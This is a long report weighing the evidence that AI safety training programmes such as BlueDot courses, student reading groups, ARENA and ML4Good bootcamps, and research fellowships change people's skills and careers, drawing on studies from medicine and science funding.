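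BlueDot defined a high-quality project as novel, well-communicated work that it expected others to find useful. That is a demanding standard for a project meant to take about 20 hours, and some participants found the time too short. PhD students did best in March, when 27% produced a high-quality project, perhaps because they were already used to doing research. BlueDot's admissions ratings barely predicted who would produce one. 14% of the applicants it rated "strong yes" submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of everyone else it accepted.

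Facilitators matter a lot to participants. In BlueDot Impact's *Alignment participant user interviews*, people who took the June 2024 course praised facilitators who knew the material, drew in quiet participants, and questioned whether AI companies' claims were true. Participants sometimes felt that their peers were as confused as they were and that only the facilitator could help. Attendance fell unevenly over the course, and some groups became so small that BlueDot disbanded them and moved people elsewhere. According to Jones, some participants and facilitators found this frustrating.

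The interviewers also tested participants' knowledge informally, by asking them to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback (a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers) about eight weeks after the course had covered it. Most gave an accurate but vague explanation, and few could describe the steps in detail. BlueDot had also invited people who dropped out of the course, but none replied, so the interviews covered only the more persistent participants.

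Jones came to a similar view from projects, interviews and conversations with facilitators. Participants picked up knowledge of the field very well. Their critical thinking improved less clearly, and Jones noted that the discussions did not train it very directly. Most participants went from "poor" to "okay" on research taste, which BlueDot defined as telling good research ideas from bad ones. These are subjective judgements by someone who worked on the course, and BlueDot had not measured the same skills at the start. But they are modest and match the pattern in medicine, where courses improve knowledge more reliably than skill.

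### A quarter of graduates

BlueDot Impact now claims on its website that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course. The website doesn't define an impactful role, give the number of graduates the figure is based on, or explain how BlueDot found out what they were doing.

Each of these omissions could change what the figure means. If "graduates" excludes dropouts and two-thirds of participants finish, 25% of graduates is about 17% of those who started. BlueDot also teaches governance and biosecurity, so many of the roles may be outside alignment research.

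The figure also can't apply to everyone BlueDot has taught, unless "impactful" is defined very broadly. BlueDot Impact has trained more than 10,000 people, and a quarter of them would be more than 2,500. Its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said in October 2026 that something like two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot's alumni would then make up roughly the whole field, even though some people joined it before BlueDot existed. The 25% more likely describes a subset of alumni, such as recent graduates or survey respondents.

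BlueDot has also become more selective. In 2022, it offered places to three-quarters of applicants. In April 2026, it reported rejecting more than half of applicants to its introductory course on AGI strategy and about 75% of applicants to its course on AI governance (BlueDot Impact, 2026). It was looking for people who were "already taking action", for example by applying for jobs or going to events, and it told applicants to ask themselves whether they would act on the course within six months. This is a sensible way to fill a course, but people who are already applying for jobs often get one within six months. Selecting for them makes a figure like 25% weaker evidence of the course's effect.

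BlueDot doesn't seem to have published a fuller evaluation recently. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), which lists its blog posts from January to April, includes no new study of alumni careers, and no blog title from then until mid-November refers to one. The follow-up of the 2022 course therefore remains the better evidence, even though BlueDot has since rebuilt that course.

### Groups that run themselves

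BlueDot grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge, where Bernardi ran a casual group that discussed technical AI safety papers. Many people wanted to join, but newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and didn't come back, and experienced members grew tired of explaining the same ideas. The organisers created the first curriculum largely to solve this problem. This is one group's experience, but it suggests that open reading groups are better at keeping people who already know the field than at bringing in new ones.

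Many student groups now run the course themselves. Around the start of 2024, BlueDot Impact estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula. These groups' results are much harder to find than BlueDot's, and most of what organisers have published is about attendance.

*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes the first year of a group at the University of British Columbia. About 50 people took part in its programmes and more than 150 joined its Slack workspace, but the organisers felt that they weren't "seeing much action". A couple of alumni were interested in applying to fellowships, but the organisers hadn't heard of anyone getting in. They twice invited people on their technical introductory programme to try a short project. Nobody completed one the first time, and two people turned up the second time.

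Georgia Tech's group has had more visible success. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* lists members who went on to MATS, Pivotal, ERA, the evaluation organisation METR and several SPAR projects, among others. The list shows that a student group can contain people whom selective programmes want, but little more, because we don't know how many members applied or what they would have done without the group. Georgia Tech is a leading engineering school, and some of these students would have been strong candidates anywhere.

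The same group's reading group for graduate students is better evidence of what the format produces by itself. About eight people came to a typical meeting, about five of them regularly, and the meetings led to one research project. If the project was good, that's a respectable result, since reading groups cost almost nothing. But five regulars is a small number to generalise from, and graduate students already have the time, training and supervisors to start projects.

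Getting people to the next step seems easier than getting them into research. In an earlier year at Georgia Tech, described in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, about half of those who submitted work to the group's track at a hackathon later joined its introductory fellowship or became engaged members. A later call for student researchers drew more than 30 responses and led to six projects. Growth can also have drawbacks. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes how a group of about 15 students who read papers together once a week became two large organisations within three months. The organisers reported poor retention at MIT, and thought they had focused too much on introductory programmes and too little on engineering and advanced reading groups.

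Funders tend to see total figures. Kairos, which supports university organisers through its Pathfinder programme, says the programme has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. In what it calls a "shallow retrospective", Kairos identified around 80 people who had got into full-time roles. Kairos also runs SPAR, so we can't attribute all 80 to student groups.

Independent reading groups have published even less about their members' careers. BlueDot Impact gave $3,000 to the leader of the weekly evals reading group and has since funded other groups on AI governance and cybersecurity. It reports that about 120 people attend these groups each week, which it hopes to raise to 300, but gives no figures on what they do afterwards. It does report that dozens of people have taken a BlueDot course after being referred by AI Safety Poland, which received $4,800 to organise meetups.

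These accounts suggest that self-run groups mostly pass people on to other programmes. That may be valuable, but the groups deserve only part of the credit for any member who later becomes a researcher.

### Studying alone or with a partner

Anyone can read BlueDot's materials without joining a course, so some people who never get a place will teach themselves. The best evidence that this can work comes from medicine. *The effectiveness of self-directed learning in health professions education* (Murad et al., 2010) reviewed 59 studies that compared self-directed learning with traditional teaching. Self-directed learners scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on knowledge, a moderate effect, but the difference in skills was close to zero. More advanced learners seemed to benefit more, as did those who helped choose their materials.

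That is encouraging for someone like Hanna, an experienced engineer who can pick her own papers. But the learners in these studies were mostly students and health professionals on organised programmes, with teachers who had set the goals and would notice if they stopped. Someone who reads alignment papers alone has no such support, and the main risk is that they give up.

People seem more likely to finish a course when they take it with others. Ruzuku, which sells software for running online courses, reports an average completion rate of 53.4% for courses that a group takes together on a schedule, and 41.9% for self-paced courses that people can start at any time. The format may not have caused this difference, because people who commit to fixed dates are probably keener to begin with. Keenness matters a lot in Ruzuku's data, where 78.2% of people who completed a lesson in their first week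 went on to finish, compared with 17.2% of those who didn't. Ruzuku also has an interest in showing that structured courses work.

Bernardi reports a larger gap, with completion rates averaging about 75% on BlueDot's courses and as little as 20% on Coursera, a large online course platform. But BlueDot selects its students, and many people who sign up for a free Coursera course are only browsing. Ruzuku's smaller gap is probably a better guide, though it may also be too large.

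A study partner or a small group of friends can provide some of the same accountability. In BlueDot Impact's interviews, most people said learning in a group was one reason they kept going, and several said that having to explain an idea aloud showed them they didn't understand it. But some participants found working in pairs less helpful for very technical material, because neither person might know the right answer.

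Many of them had used AI models to explain difficult papers. The models of 2024 sometimes made things up, and people only discovered this at the session. Today's models are far more reliable, so a pair of beginners with a good model may now get much of the technical help that once required a facilitator. BlueDot's interviews are too old to show whether this is true. The pair would also still lack a facilitator to notice if they stopped turning up.

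## Do short intensive courses build research skill?

A short intensive course can probably teach someone to build and test machine-learning models, but nobody has shown that it makes anyone better at research. The most careful study of short courses for young scientists found no lasting benefit, and the evidence from alignment bootcamps consists mostly of participants' ratings of themselves. Participants are sure that bootcamps teach much more than reading groups do. They ought to, since five weeks at ARENA take up about as many hours as five years of fortnightly meetings at the Lausanne reading group, and bootcamps also provide teachers, exercises and other people working on the same problem.

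### PhD students who went to boot camps

Many American universities run boot camps of two days to two weeks for new PhD students, or summer "bridge" programmes of four to eight weeks. *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) found nearly $28 million in active federal grants for these courses. The case for the courses rested mainly on surveys of how much participants had liked them.

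The researchers followed 294 students who started PhDs in the life sciences at 53 universities in autumn 2014. Forty-eight of them attended a boot camp or bridge programme in the summer before or after their first year. The researchers asked every student for a research proposal or report they had written alone, once before the PhD and again at the end of the first and second years. Two biologists scored each piece without knowing who wrote it. They marked 13 skills out of three points each, including framing a testable hypothesis, choosing controls and recognising a study's limitations, and their scores agreed closely. These scores come closer to measuring research ability than a journal club's appraisal test does, because the students had to devise the hypotheses and designs themselves.

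Feldon and colleagues also checked the students' publications and surveyed them about their confidence, their advisers and their sense of belonging. In all, they made 115 comparisons between students who had attended a boot camp and students who hadn't. Two differences were statistically significant when they controlled only for gender, and four when they also controlled for ethnicity, international status and previous research experience. All of these favoured the students who hadn't attended. Chance alone would produce about six significant differences in that many comparisons, and none remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

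The researchers suspect that earlier participants were so pleased because people mistake an intense experience for an effective one. In one experiment they cite, students who took a statistics course over six months understood it better than students who covered the same material in eight weeks. Yet other research has found that learners tend to feel they learn more when the teaching is packed together. The boot camps may also have come too early. Students seem to improve little at experimental design until they can use the literature and form a testable hypothesis, so a week on design may be wasted on someone who can't yet do either.

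### How much a null result rules out

With 48 students in one group and 246 in the other, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations on any single outcome. If boot camps had improved only one of the 115 outcomes, the correction for multiple comparisons would have raised the detectable difference to about 0.7. An effect as large as the one in the surgeons' internet journal club would probably have been detected, provided it lasted. An effect of 0.2, which would be a good result for a one-week course, could easily have been missed.

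For the skills that boot camps taught most often, most P values were between 0.7 and 0.9. In groups of this size, a P value of 0.8 corresponds to a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus roughly 0.3. The best estimate is therefore close to zero, but a modest benefit or harm would also fit the data.

The students were not randomised, which could have biased the result in either direction. Departments may have sent the students they were most worried about, and if the boot camps helped those students catch up, the comparison would show no effect even though the courses had worked. If keener students signed up instead, the null result is even stronger evidence against boot camps. The writing samples from before the PhD reduce this problem but don't remove it, since two students who write equally well at the start may still improve at different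 rates.

Everyone in the study was also doing a PhD, so Feldon and colleagues tested whether a short course adds anything lasting to two years of supervised research. Those two years could have hidden a real gain from the course. The study is therefore a fairly good guide to what ARENA adds for someone who goes straight on to a long fellowship, but it is less useful for judging what a bootcamp would do for someone like Hanna, the software engineer, if she got no other training.

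The paper also describes no test of computer programming, a skill that matters for alignment research, although boot camps had taught it to 23 of the 48 students. The students' writing might show whether they had analysed their data sensibly, but not whether they had become faster at writing code.

### The case for short workshops

The Carpentries, a volunteer organisation that teaches coding and data skills to researchers, responded within months in *When Do Workshops Work?* (Word, 2017). Word accepted that people learn more when teaching is spread out, but argued that this is often impossible because there are too few teachers or because researchers need a skill before the next semester. Word mainly objected that the study had combined courses with different aims. If a dozen of the 48 students had been taught to write grant proposals and another dozen to analyse data, each course could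 have succeeded at its own task without a visible effect on the average for all 48.

This objection is reasonable. Feldon and colleagues looked separately at the skills that boot camps taught most often, but they compared all 48 participants, including those whose course had not covered the skill, with everyone else.

Word's evidence that workshops do work is weaker. It comes from a long-term survey of 530 people who had attended the Carpentries' workshops, most of which last two days. Of the respondents, 77% said they were more confident with the tools they had been taught, 65% said they were more confident working with data, and 54% said the workshop had led them to make their analyses more reproducible. Word also reports that the share who used the tools daily rose by 14.5%, and the share who did not use them fell by 11.1%.

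Word argues that people can judge their own confidence and working habits better than their own skill. That seems right, and people surely know whether they write code every day. But researchers tend to sign up for a coding workshop when they are about to need code, so many would have been programming more a year later anyway. The survey had no comparison group to show how many.

Later defenders have concentrated on making short courses better. *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* (2023) set out the Bicycle Principles, recommendations that apply research on teaching and inclusion to workshops and bootcamps. It points out that scientists' skills go out of date quickly. Life-science publications mentioning machine learning rose from 1,487 in 2012 to 30,684 in 2022, and few established researchers can go back to university each time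 their field changes. This is a good argument for having short courses, and the principles may well improve them, but agreement on how to teach doesn't show how much people learn. As recently as 2025, *Modular, focused data science education improves biomedical learners' abilities* observed that data-science courses had multiplied without robust studies of whether they worked.

### What ARENA's participants say they learned

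ARENA offers more evidence than most bootcamps because it surveys participants at the start and end of the course and publishes the results. The report on its eighth bootcamp covers the five weeks from 25 May to 26 June 2026. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations before starting their projects. In the interpretability week, they built a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) and tried to replicate results from well-known papers on how transformers work internally.

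ARENA received 571 applications. It puts the number of offers at 30 in one place and 35 in another, so it accepted about 5% or 6% of applicants. Twenty-six people finished the course, 12 of whom had a doctorate or were working on one. They rated themselves out of 10 before the first day and again on the last:

| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks | 4.3 | 7.0 |
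| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Evaluations of language models | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Building a simple transformer from scratch | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| Building an agent with PPO, a reinforcement learning method | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Designing an evaluation | 5.0 | 8.1 |

All 26 answered both surveys, so these averages don't have the low-response problem of most alumni surveys. The ratings for specific tasks are also fairly believable, since someone who built their first PPO agent last week has good reason to feel more able to build another.

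But they built it with a partner, a teaching assistant they could message on Slack, and exercises designed to be solvable. The ratings can't show whether they could do it alone six months later. Some participants also rated themselves too low before the course, so part of their apparent gain is a correction. When ARENA asked participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been, most thought they had been about right, a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, and two said they had overestimated.

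Participants can gain confidence in designing evaluations without learning to judge their quality, which is the harder skill. At the end, participants rated themselves higher on evaluations than on interpretability or reinforcement learning, and their confidence in designing an evaluation had risen by about three points. Yet some wanted clearer guidance on what distinguishes a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance.

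ARENA could get better evidence with little extra work, because it already gives applicants a coding test. It could give participants a similar test at the end of the course and again six months later. It could also invite people who won a place but did not attend to take the same tests. They would be a better comparison group than rejected applicants because they passed the same selection process as the participants. ARENA reports that eight people in the latest round did not attend because of "a mixture of personal circumstances". Eight is too few to show much, but ARENA has run eight bootcamps and could combine several rounds. Some of these people may also have stayed away because they had found something better, which could skew the comparison.

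### Time saved

Participants estimated that learning the material to the same standard alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks on average. ARENA compares this with the programme's five weeks. However, the 9.6 weeks is the sum of the estimates for the four taught weeks and excludes the project week, so the implied saving is about 5.6 weeks per participant.

The estimates vary widely by subject. Participants thought reinforcement learning would have taken them 3.3 weeks to learn alone and evaluations only 1.3, so by their own account a good teacher saved them little time on evaluations. The estimate for interpretability fell from 3.5 weeks at the sixth bootcamp to 3.2 at the seventh and 2.4 at the eighth. AI models may have made interpretability easier to study alone. Participants may also have covered less, since several said that they or others got through only about half of the week's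 interpretability material.

These are guesses about something participants never tried, and they assume that participants would have finished. Some doubted that they would have. One told ARENA that the main benefit was the structure and motivation "for it to actually happen", rather than the speed. Another didn't think they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. If most people in their position would have given up in the second week, ARENA's effect on what they know is much larger than a saving of 5.6 weeks. A follow-up of people who set out to study ARENA's free materials alone would help show how many give up.

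### Jobs that came before the course

On the last day of the ARENA bootcamp, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months. All six had received their offers before the bootcamp began, so it can't have got them hired, although it may have made them better at the work. Eight participants had come from AI safety work or another fellowship. A placement rate calculated a year from now would count all these people as successes.

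Another six were in the middle of applying for particular jobs, and two of them said their applications were a direct result of being at ARENA and the London office that hosts it. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither had been hired. Of the rest, eight were actively applying for jobs, five planned to, and one intended to work in a neighbouring field.

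The last day of a course is too early to judge its effect on careers, and ARENA expects a fuller picture as participants hear back from employers. So far, it can report a change in intentions. Participants' confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, and 18 of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly. At the previous bootcamp, confidence rose by only 0.4 points, but participants enjoyed the course more, rating it 9.7 out of 10 compared with 8.8 for the latest one. The latest group had spent a heatwave in rooms without air conditioning, 40 minutes from the office, so the enjoyment ratings evidently reflect much more than what participants learned.

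The contacts participants make may matter as much for their careers as the teaching. When ARENA asked participants to name the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 mentioned machine-learning skills and 12 mentioned people they had met. Participants learned most about the wider field over lunches and dinners with researchers from other organisations. Neither a test of coding skill nor a comparison with people who had studied the same exercises at home would capture this benefit.

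### ML4Good counts its costs

ML4Good runs shorter and less specialised courses. Its bootcamps last eight days, and it offers one track for people with a technical background and another on governance and strategy (ML4Good, 2026). It takes about 20 people at a time and provides free teaching, food and housing. Participants agree to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation.

The 2026 audit of talent programmes prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used in a funding application. ML4Good was not one of the 17 programmes audited. It gives the response rate of its alumni survey, tries to estimate what happened to the people who didn't reply, and reports a cost per outcome that includes overheads as well as the direct cost of each bootcamp. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before it sent out the survey, which made it harder to pick whichever ones came out best, though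 the bootcamps had already taken place.

This is more careful than most of the field's evaluations, but an estimate for non-respondents is still partly a guess unless someone traces at least a few of them. ML4Good also acknowledges that it has no comparison group, and aims to have one for its next cohort. Until then, its cost per outcome has the same weakness as BlueDot's, because the cost of each additional person in the field could be several times higher, depending on how many alumni would have entered it anyway.

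Eight days is unlikely to produce a researcher, and ML4Good's participants don't necessarily expect it to. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon* is by a project manager with no machine-learning background, who applied partly to find out whether the arguments about AI risk held up in discussion with people who took them seriously. The manager thought the course too broad for anyone who wanted deep technical training, and came away with working knowledge and contacts rather than expertise. That may be what someone deciding whether to change careers needs.

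### What a few weeks could teach

Short courses seem most likely to work for skills that people can practise many times in a few days, with someone there to correct them. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of such courses in ear, nose and throat surgery, reports that several studies of medical students found better knowledge, confidence and clinical performance afterwards. The benefits appear to last for up to six months, but it is uncertain whether they last longer. Most of ARENA's exercises are similar, because participants can run their code, see whether it works, and try again the same day. ARENA therefore plausibly teaches people to implement standard methods, though they may forget much of this unless they use it soon.

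The skills may also go out of date. When ARENA asked what else it should teach, agentic coding was among the most frequent requests. As AI models do more of the programming, knowing how to write a training loop by hand will matter less for its own sake, though it may still help researchers notice when a model has written a bad one.

Bootcamps are much less likely to build research judgment. People probably need to pursue a few questions that turn out not to be worth asking before they can tell which ones are, and a one-week project leaves no time for that. Even a year may be too short. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact* (2026) compared undergraduates on one-year and two-year research programmes. The two-year students had higher ratings for research skills and more publications, although they had also had longer to publish, and they were no more likely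 to go on to graduate school. A shorter programme may therefore be enough to keep people on the path to research without making them as good at it.

Spreading the same hours over a longer period might help people remember more. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a part-time, 14-week technical alignment course for people who can't leave a job or family to live in London for a month. If TARA and ARENA gave their participants the same coding test before the course and six months after it, they could start to learn whether the slower format works better. They would need to account for differences in who applies, and ideally would randomly assign people willing to take either course.

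## Do longer research fellowships change careers in medicine and science?

Two or three years of supervised research at a leading institution can probably lead people to become researchers when they would otherwise have done something else. The best evidence comes from doctors who trained at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the Vietnam War. Studies of more ordinary awards have found smaller benefits. In one of the most careful of these studies, winning a grant helped scientists' careers a good deal but did not visibly change their research output.

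### The Yellow Berets

From 1953, the NIH's Associate Training Program brought young doctors to its campus in Bethesda, Maryland, to do research under NIH scientists. Most stayed two years and some stayed three. They could take evening courses in basic science. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who worked at the NIH in the programme's early years, thought it important that they chose their own problems rather than working on their supervisor's.

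The programme also counted as military service. By the late 1960s, the United States was drafting about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year, and many doctors with little interest in research applied to avoid going to Vietnam. The draft makes the programme unusually informative, because most people who apply for research fellowships normally already want to do research.

Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2021), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, studied 3,075 men who applied to the programme between 1965 and 1975. All had passed a paper screening and been interviewed in Bethesda; 1,929 attended the programme and 1,146 did not. Researchers had thought the non-attendees' records were lost until an archivist found their index cards in 2015. Azoulay and colleagues traced the men's careers up to 2017, when the youngest was 65.

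| | Attended | Interviewed but did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 69% | 46% |
| Publications over career | 77.8 | 37.3 |
| NIH grants over career | $12.4 million | $4.5 million |
| Joined the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% |

"Elite" here means winning a Nobel Prize, joining one of two national academies, or receiving one of two prestigious research awards.

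Selection explains part of each gap. The men who got in were more likely to have published already, to hold a PhD, and to have studied at a medical school with a lot of research funding. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each applicant's chance of admission from his record, and gave more weight to non-attendees who resembled the applicants the NIH usually admitted. In one version, a non-attendee with an estimated 80% chance of admission counts 16 times as much as one with a 20% chance.

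After this adjustment, attending raised the chance of starting in a research job by 17 percentage points and the number of career publications by 68%. The odds of choosing a research-focused job doubled, which the paper's abstract incorrectly describes as participants being twice as likely to choose one. Even the unadjusted probabilities were 69% and 46%, a ratio of 1.5.

The adjustment reduced the estimated effects on research output by between a quarter and a half. This suggests that simply comparing accepted and rejected applicants can substantially overstate a fellowship's effects, even when all of them were good enough to reach the interview.

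The benefit was at least as large among the roughly 60% of applicants who had published nothing when they applied. But the share of attendees in research jobs fell from 69% at the start of their careers to 52% at the end, so a programme that counts its alumni soon after they finish may overstate how many long-term researchers it has added.

### What the interviewers might have noticed

Weighting can only correct for what was in the applicants' records. If the interviewers could recognise a future scientist from a short conversation, the men they chose would have done better than the men they rejected, even without the fellowship.

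Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the NIH programme's interviewers could learn much about applicants beyond what was on their CVs. Psychologists have generally found that unstructured interviews add little to that information. In 1979, legislators forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 students it had rejected after interview, and they did about as well as their classmates. Harold Varmus, who won a Nobel Prize in 1989, thought he had got into the NIH programme largely because he had studied literature. His interviewer's wife was a poet who complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books.

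Still, the study did not randomly assign who attended. The researchers considered using the draft lottery, which assigned numbers by date of birth, but a man's number did not help predict whether he attended. Attendees had also applied to more NIH institutes than non-attendees (an average of 3.9 against 2.9), which may mean they were keener.

Selection is unlikely to explain everything, partly because the programme seems to have changed the kind of research people did. Basic science made up 20% of attendees' papers and 10% of other applicants', and attendees also did more work connecting laboratory findings to disease, an NIH speciality. Interviewers probably couldn't have picked people for a style of research that most of them had never tried.

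The effect also grew with time spent at the NIH. Men who stayed two years published 49% more over their careers than non-attendees, and men who stayed three years or more published 106% more. A third year would add little to the prestige of having been there, so this suggests people were learning something. But supervisors had two years to see who was promising, and may have encouraged those people to stay.

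Anthony Fauci, who later ran the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, said the programme had made his career, and that without it he would probably be practising medicine in New York. This is the same sort of evidence as Hanna, the software engineer, answering "probably not" to a survey question about whether she would have found her job without the fellowship. Fauci's programme also has a comparison group, which supports his claim at least on average.

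Many people in the comparison group learned research elsewhere, so attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall. The estimates therefore measure how much better the NIH was than the next best option at a time when it had few rivals. Its effect on publications was smaller for later applicants, and the researchers think this is because good training had become easier to find outside the NIH.

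### Just above and just below the line

Regression discontinuity lets researchers estimate an award's effect without guessing what the selectors noticed. It works when reviewers score every application and the funder sets a cutoff score. Researchers plot applicants' later success against their scores. Success normally rises smoothly with the score, because stronger applicants do better whether or not they win. If it jumps at the cutoff, the award is the likely reason, since applicants who barely won should be much like near-miss applicants, who scored just below the cutoff.

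Funders sometimes reject applicants above the line or fund those below it, and a "fuzzy" version of the method allows for this. Suppose crossing the line raises an applicant's chance of funding by 80 percentage points and the chance of a later research job by 8 points. Dividing 8 by 0.8 gives an estimated effect of 10 points for the award itself.

The method removes most of the selection effect for people near the cutoff, but it doesn't show why an award helped, because someone who wins by a single point still gets all the money, training and prestige.

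*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used this method on applications for an NIH postdoctoral fellowship between 1980 and 2000. The fellowship pays for scientists with a recent doctorate to do research in a mentor's laboratory. Winning it led to about one more publication over the next five years, a 20% increase. An ordinary regression gave a similar estimate, so selection may not have been a large problem here.

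Many of the rejected applicants probably had a mentor too, so this result is hard to attribute to mentorship. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, studied the same fellowship and described what rejected applicants do. Some take a post on a mentor's grant, some find other funding or apply again, and some leave academic research. For those who stay, the fellowship mainly adds their own funding, more freedom to choose a project, and a line on the CV. The 20% is a reasonable estimate of the combined value of those benefits, but it is weak evidence about the value of supervised research.

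Heggeness and colleagues also argue that regression discontinuity is the wrong method for this fellowship, because after reviewers score the applications, NIH staff may pass over a high-ranked proposal for a lower-ranked one that fits an institute's priorities. They instead matched winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. They found that the fellowship raised the chance of winning a later NIH research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, and of winning a major independent grant by 2.6 to 4.6 points. Matching could also mislead, because the staff may have seen something in the winners that the data don't capture. But both methods produced modest estimates of the benefit.

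One reason this benefit was so much smaller than the benefit to the Yellow Berets may be that the applicants already had doctorates and were trying to stay in research. The Yellow Berets were young doctors in Bethesda who could easily have spent their lives treating patients, so their programme had more room to change their careers.

Undergraduates are also at a stage where they might or might not become scientists. *Broadening participation* followed students from two American research-training programmes, RISE and MARC, for 20 years. They completed PhDs at a substantially higher rate than matched non-participants, and the difference remained after adjusting for grades and for whether the students had intended to become scientists. Both programmes combined mentoring and research experience with financial support and help in preparing for graduate school, so the comparison can't separate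 their effects. The matching used 11 recorded characteristics, which may not have captured how determined the students were.

### How an award can help without teaching anything

The Veni is a €250,000 research grant for recent PhDs in the Netherlands, not a training programme. The Dutch research council awards it strictly by score. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants who scored just above the cutoff with those who scored just below it.

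Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in research funding than the near misses, not counting the Veni itself. About 26% of the narrow winners won the council's mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the near misses. Ten to sixteen years after the competition, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the near misses.

However, the grant did not measurably improve their research. Higher-ranked applicants had more publications and citations than lower-ranked ones, but neither measure jumped at the funding cutoff, and the pattern looked the same before and after the competition. Publication counts can miss better or riskier work, but if €250,000 had made people much better scientists, some effect would probably have appeared in these measures.

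Bol and colleagues suggest two main explanations for the winners' later success. One is the prestige of the earlier award, which reviewers of personal grants may rely on because it is difficult to judge how promising an applicant is. The other is that winners were more likely to apply again, with 59% of the narrow winners applying for the mid-career grant, compared with 40% of the near misses. This gap was not because the near misses had left academia or moved abroad.

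The figures give a rough idea of how much each explanation matters. About 44% of the narrow winners who applied for a mid-career grant got one, compared with 25% of the near misses who applied. If the winners had applied as often as they did but succeeded at the near misses' rate, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant, rather than 26%. Their higher success rate accounts for the difference, and could reflect prestige or the time the first grant gave them to write a better proposal.

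An alignment fellowship could work in the same way. Suppose Hanna and another engineer are equally good, but she gets the last place on a fellowship and he just misses it. An employer interviews her because of the fellowship on her CV, and she gets the job. The job gives her colleagues, computing power and a public record of research, which help her get the next job. Even if she learned nothing in her twelve weeks, a regression discontinuity on many such pairs would correctly show that the fellowship had changed people's careers.

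Which of these is happening matters to the organisers because better mentors or a longer programme should increase the benefit if it comes from training. If employers are mainly using admission to the fellowship as a filter, the organisers could get much of the same result by publishing a list of the people they had admitted, without running the programme.

Rejection may also do harm. Without the Veni programme, some of the near misses might have gone on applying for grants with more confidence. Comparing winners with near misses therefore counts any discouragement from rejection as if it were a benefit of winning. Bol and colleagues propose that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost almost nothing.

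Some grants for young scientists don't seem to have helped. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared winners and losers of Russian grants in medicine, and found that the winners' articles, citations and completed doctorates increased no more than the losers'. Combining the Russian data with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark suggested a small effect on publications. The author thought even this was because the winners were already more productive and were still developing as scientists, rather than because of the money.

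### Near misses who carried on

Rejection does not always hold people back. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH R01 grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. They had applied between 1990 and 2005, and the grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Before the decision, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on all 11 characteristics the researchers checked. The R01 pays for an independent scientist's own research rather than training, so the comparison shows the combined effect of money, prestige and being turned down.

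A near miss raised the chance of permanently leaving the NIH system within ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. The near misses who remained published about as many papers as the winners who remained, but over the first five years 16.1% of their papers were hits (among the 5% most cited in their field and year), compared with 13.3% for the winners. They did so with $0.29 million less each in NIH funding over those years.

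The near misses still came out ahead when Wang and colleagues adjusted for people dropping out. The weaker or less determined near misses may have given up, which would have left the best of one group being compared with nearly all of the other. To test this, the researchers removed narrow winners from the data until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed the ones with the fewest hits and the most publications, which raised the remaining winners' hit rate.

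This demanding test makes it more likely that people learned from failure itself or worked harder because of it. It's less clear what changed, because the researchers found that switching topics, moving institution and finding better collaborators didn't account for the gap. Their fuzzy regression discontinuity also favoured the near misses, but its p-values were 0.041 and 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the true advantage may well be smaller than they estimate.

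The near misses' higher hit rate also has to be weighed against the number who left. Suppose that 80 of every 100 narrow winners and 67 of every 100 near misses stayed in the system, and that everyone who stayed published equally often. The two groups would then produce almost the same number of hit papers, because the near misses' higher hit rate would make up for their smaller numbers. An evaluator who counted the people who stayed would conclude that the grant had worked, one who compared their hit rates would conclude that it had backfired, and one who counted all the hit papers would find almost no difference.

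### Schooling without the money, and money without the schooling

Most awards combine several kinds of support, which makes it hard to tell which kind helps. Start-Up Chile, a government-sponsored business accelerator, is useful here because it gave some new companies money and a shared workspace, and gave others the same support plus schooling in how to run a business.

*The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) used regression discontinuity to estimate the effects of giving companies money and workspace, with and without schooling. Receiving all three significantly improved companies' performance. There was no evidence that money and workspace helped on their own.

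This is the only one of these studies that comes close to isolating the effect of teaching, and it suggests that teaching matters. But no company received the schooling without the money, so the study doesn't show that schooling would work alone. Being chosen for the schooling may also have impressed investors, in which case some of its apparent effect is due to prestige.

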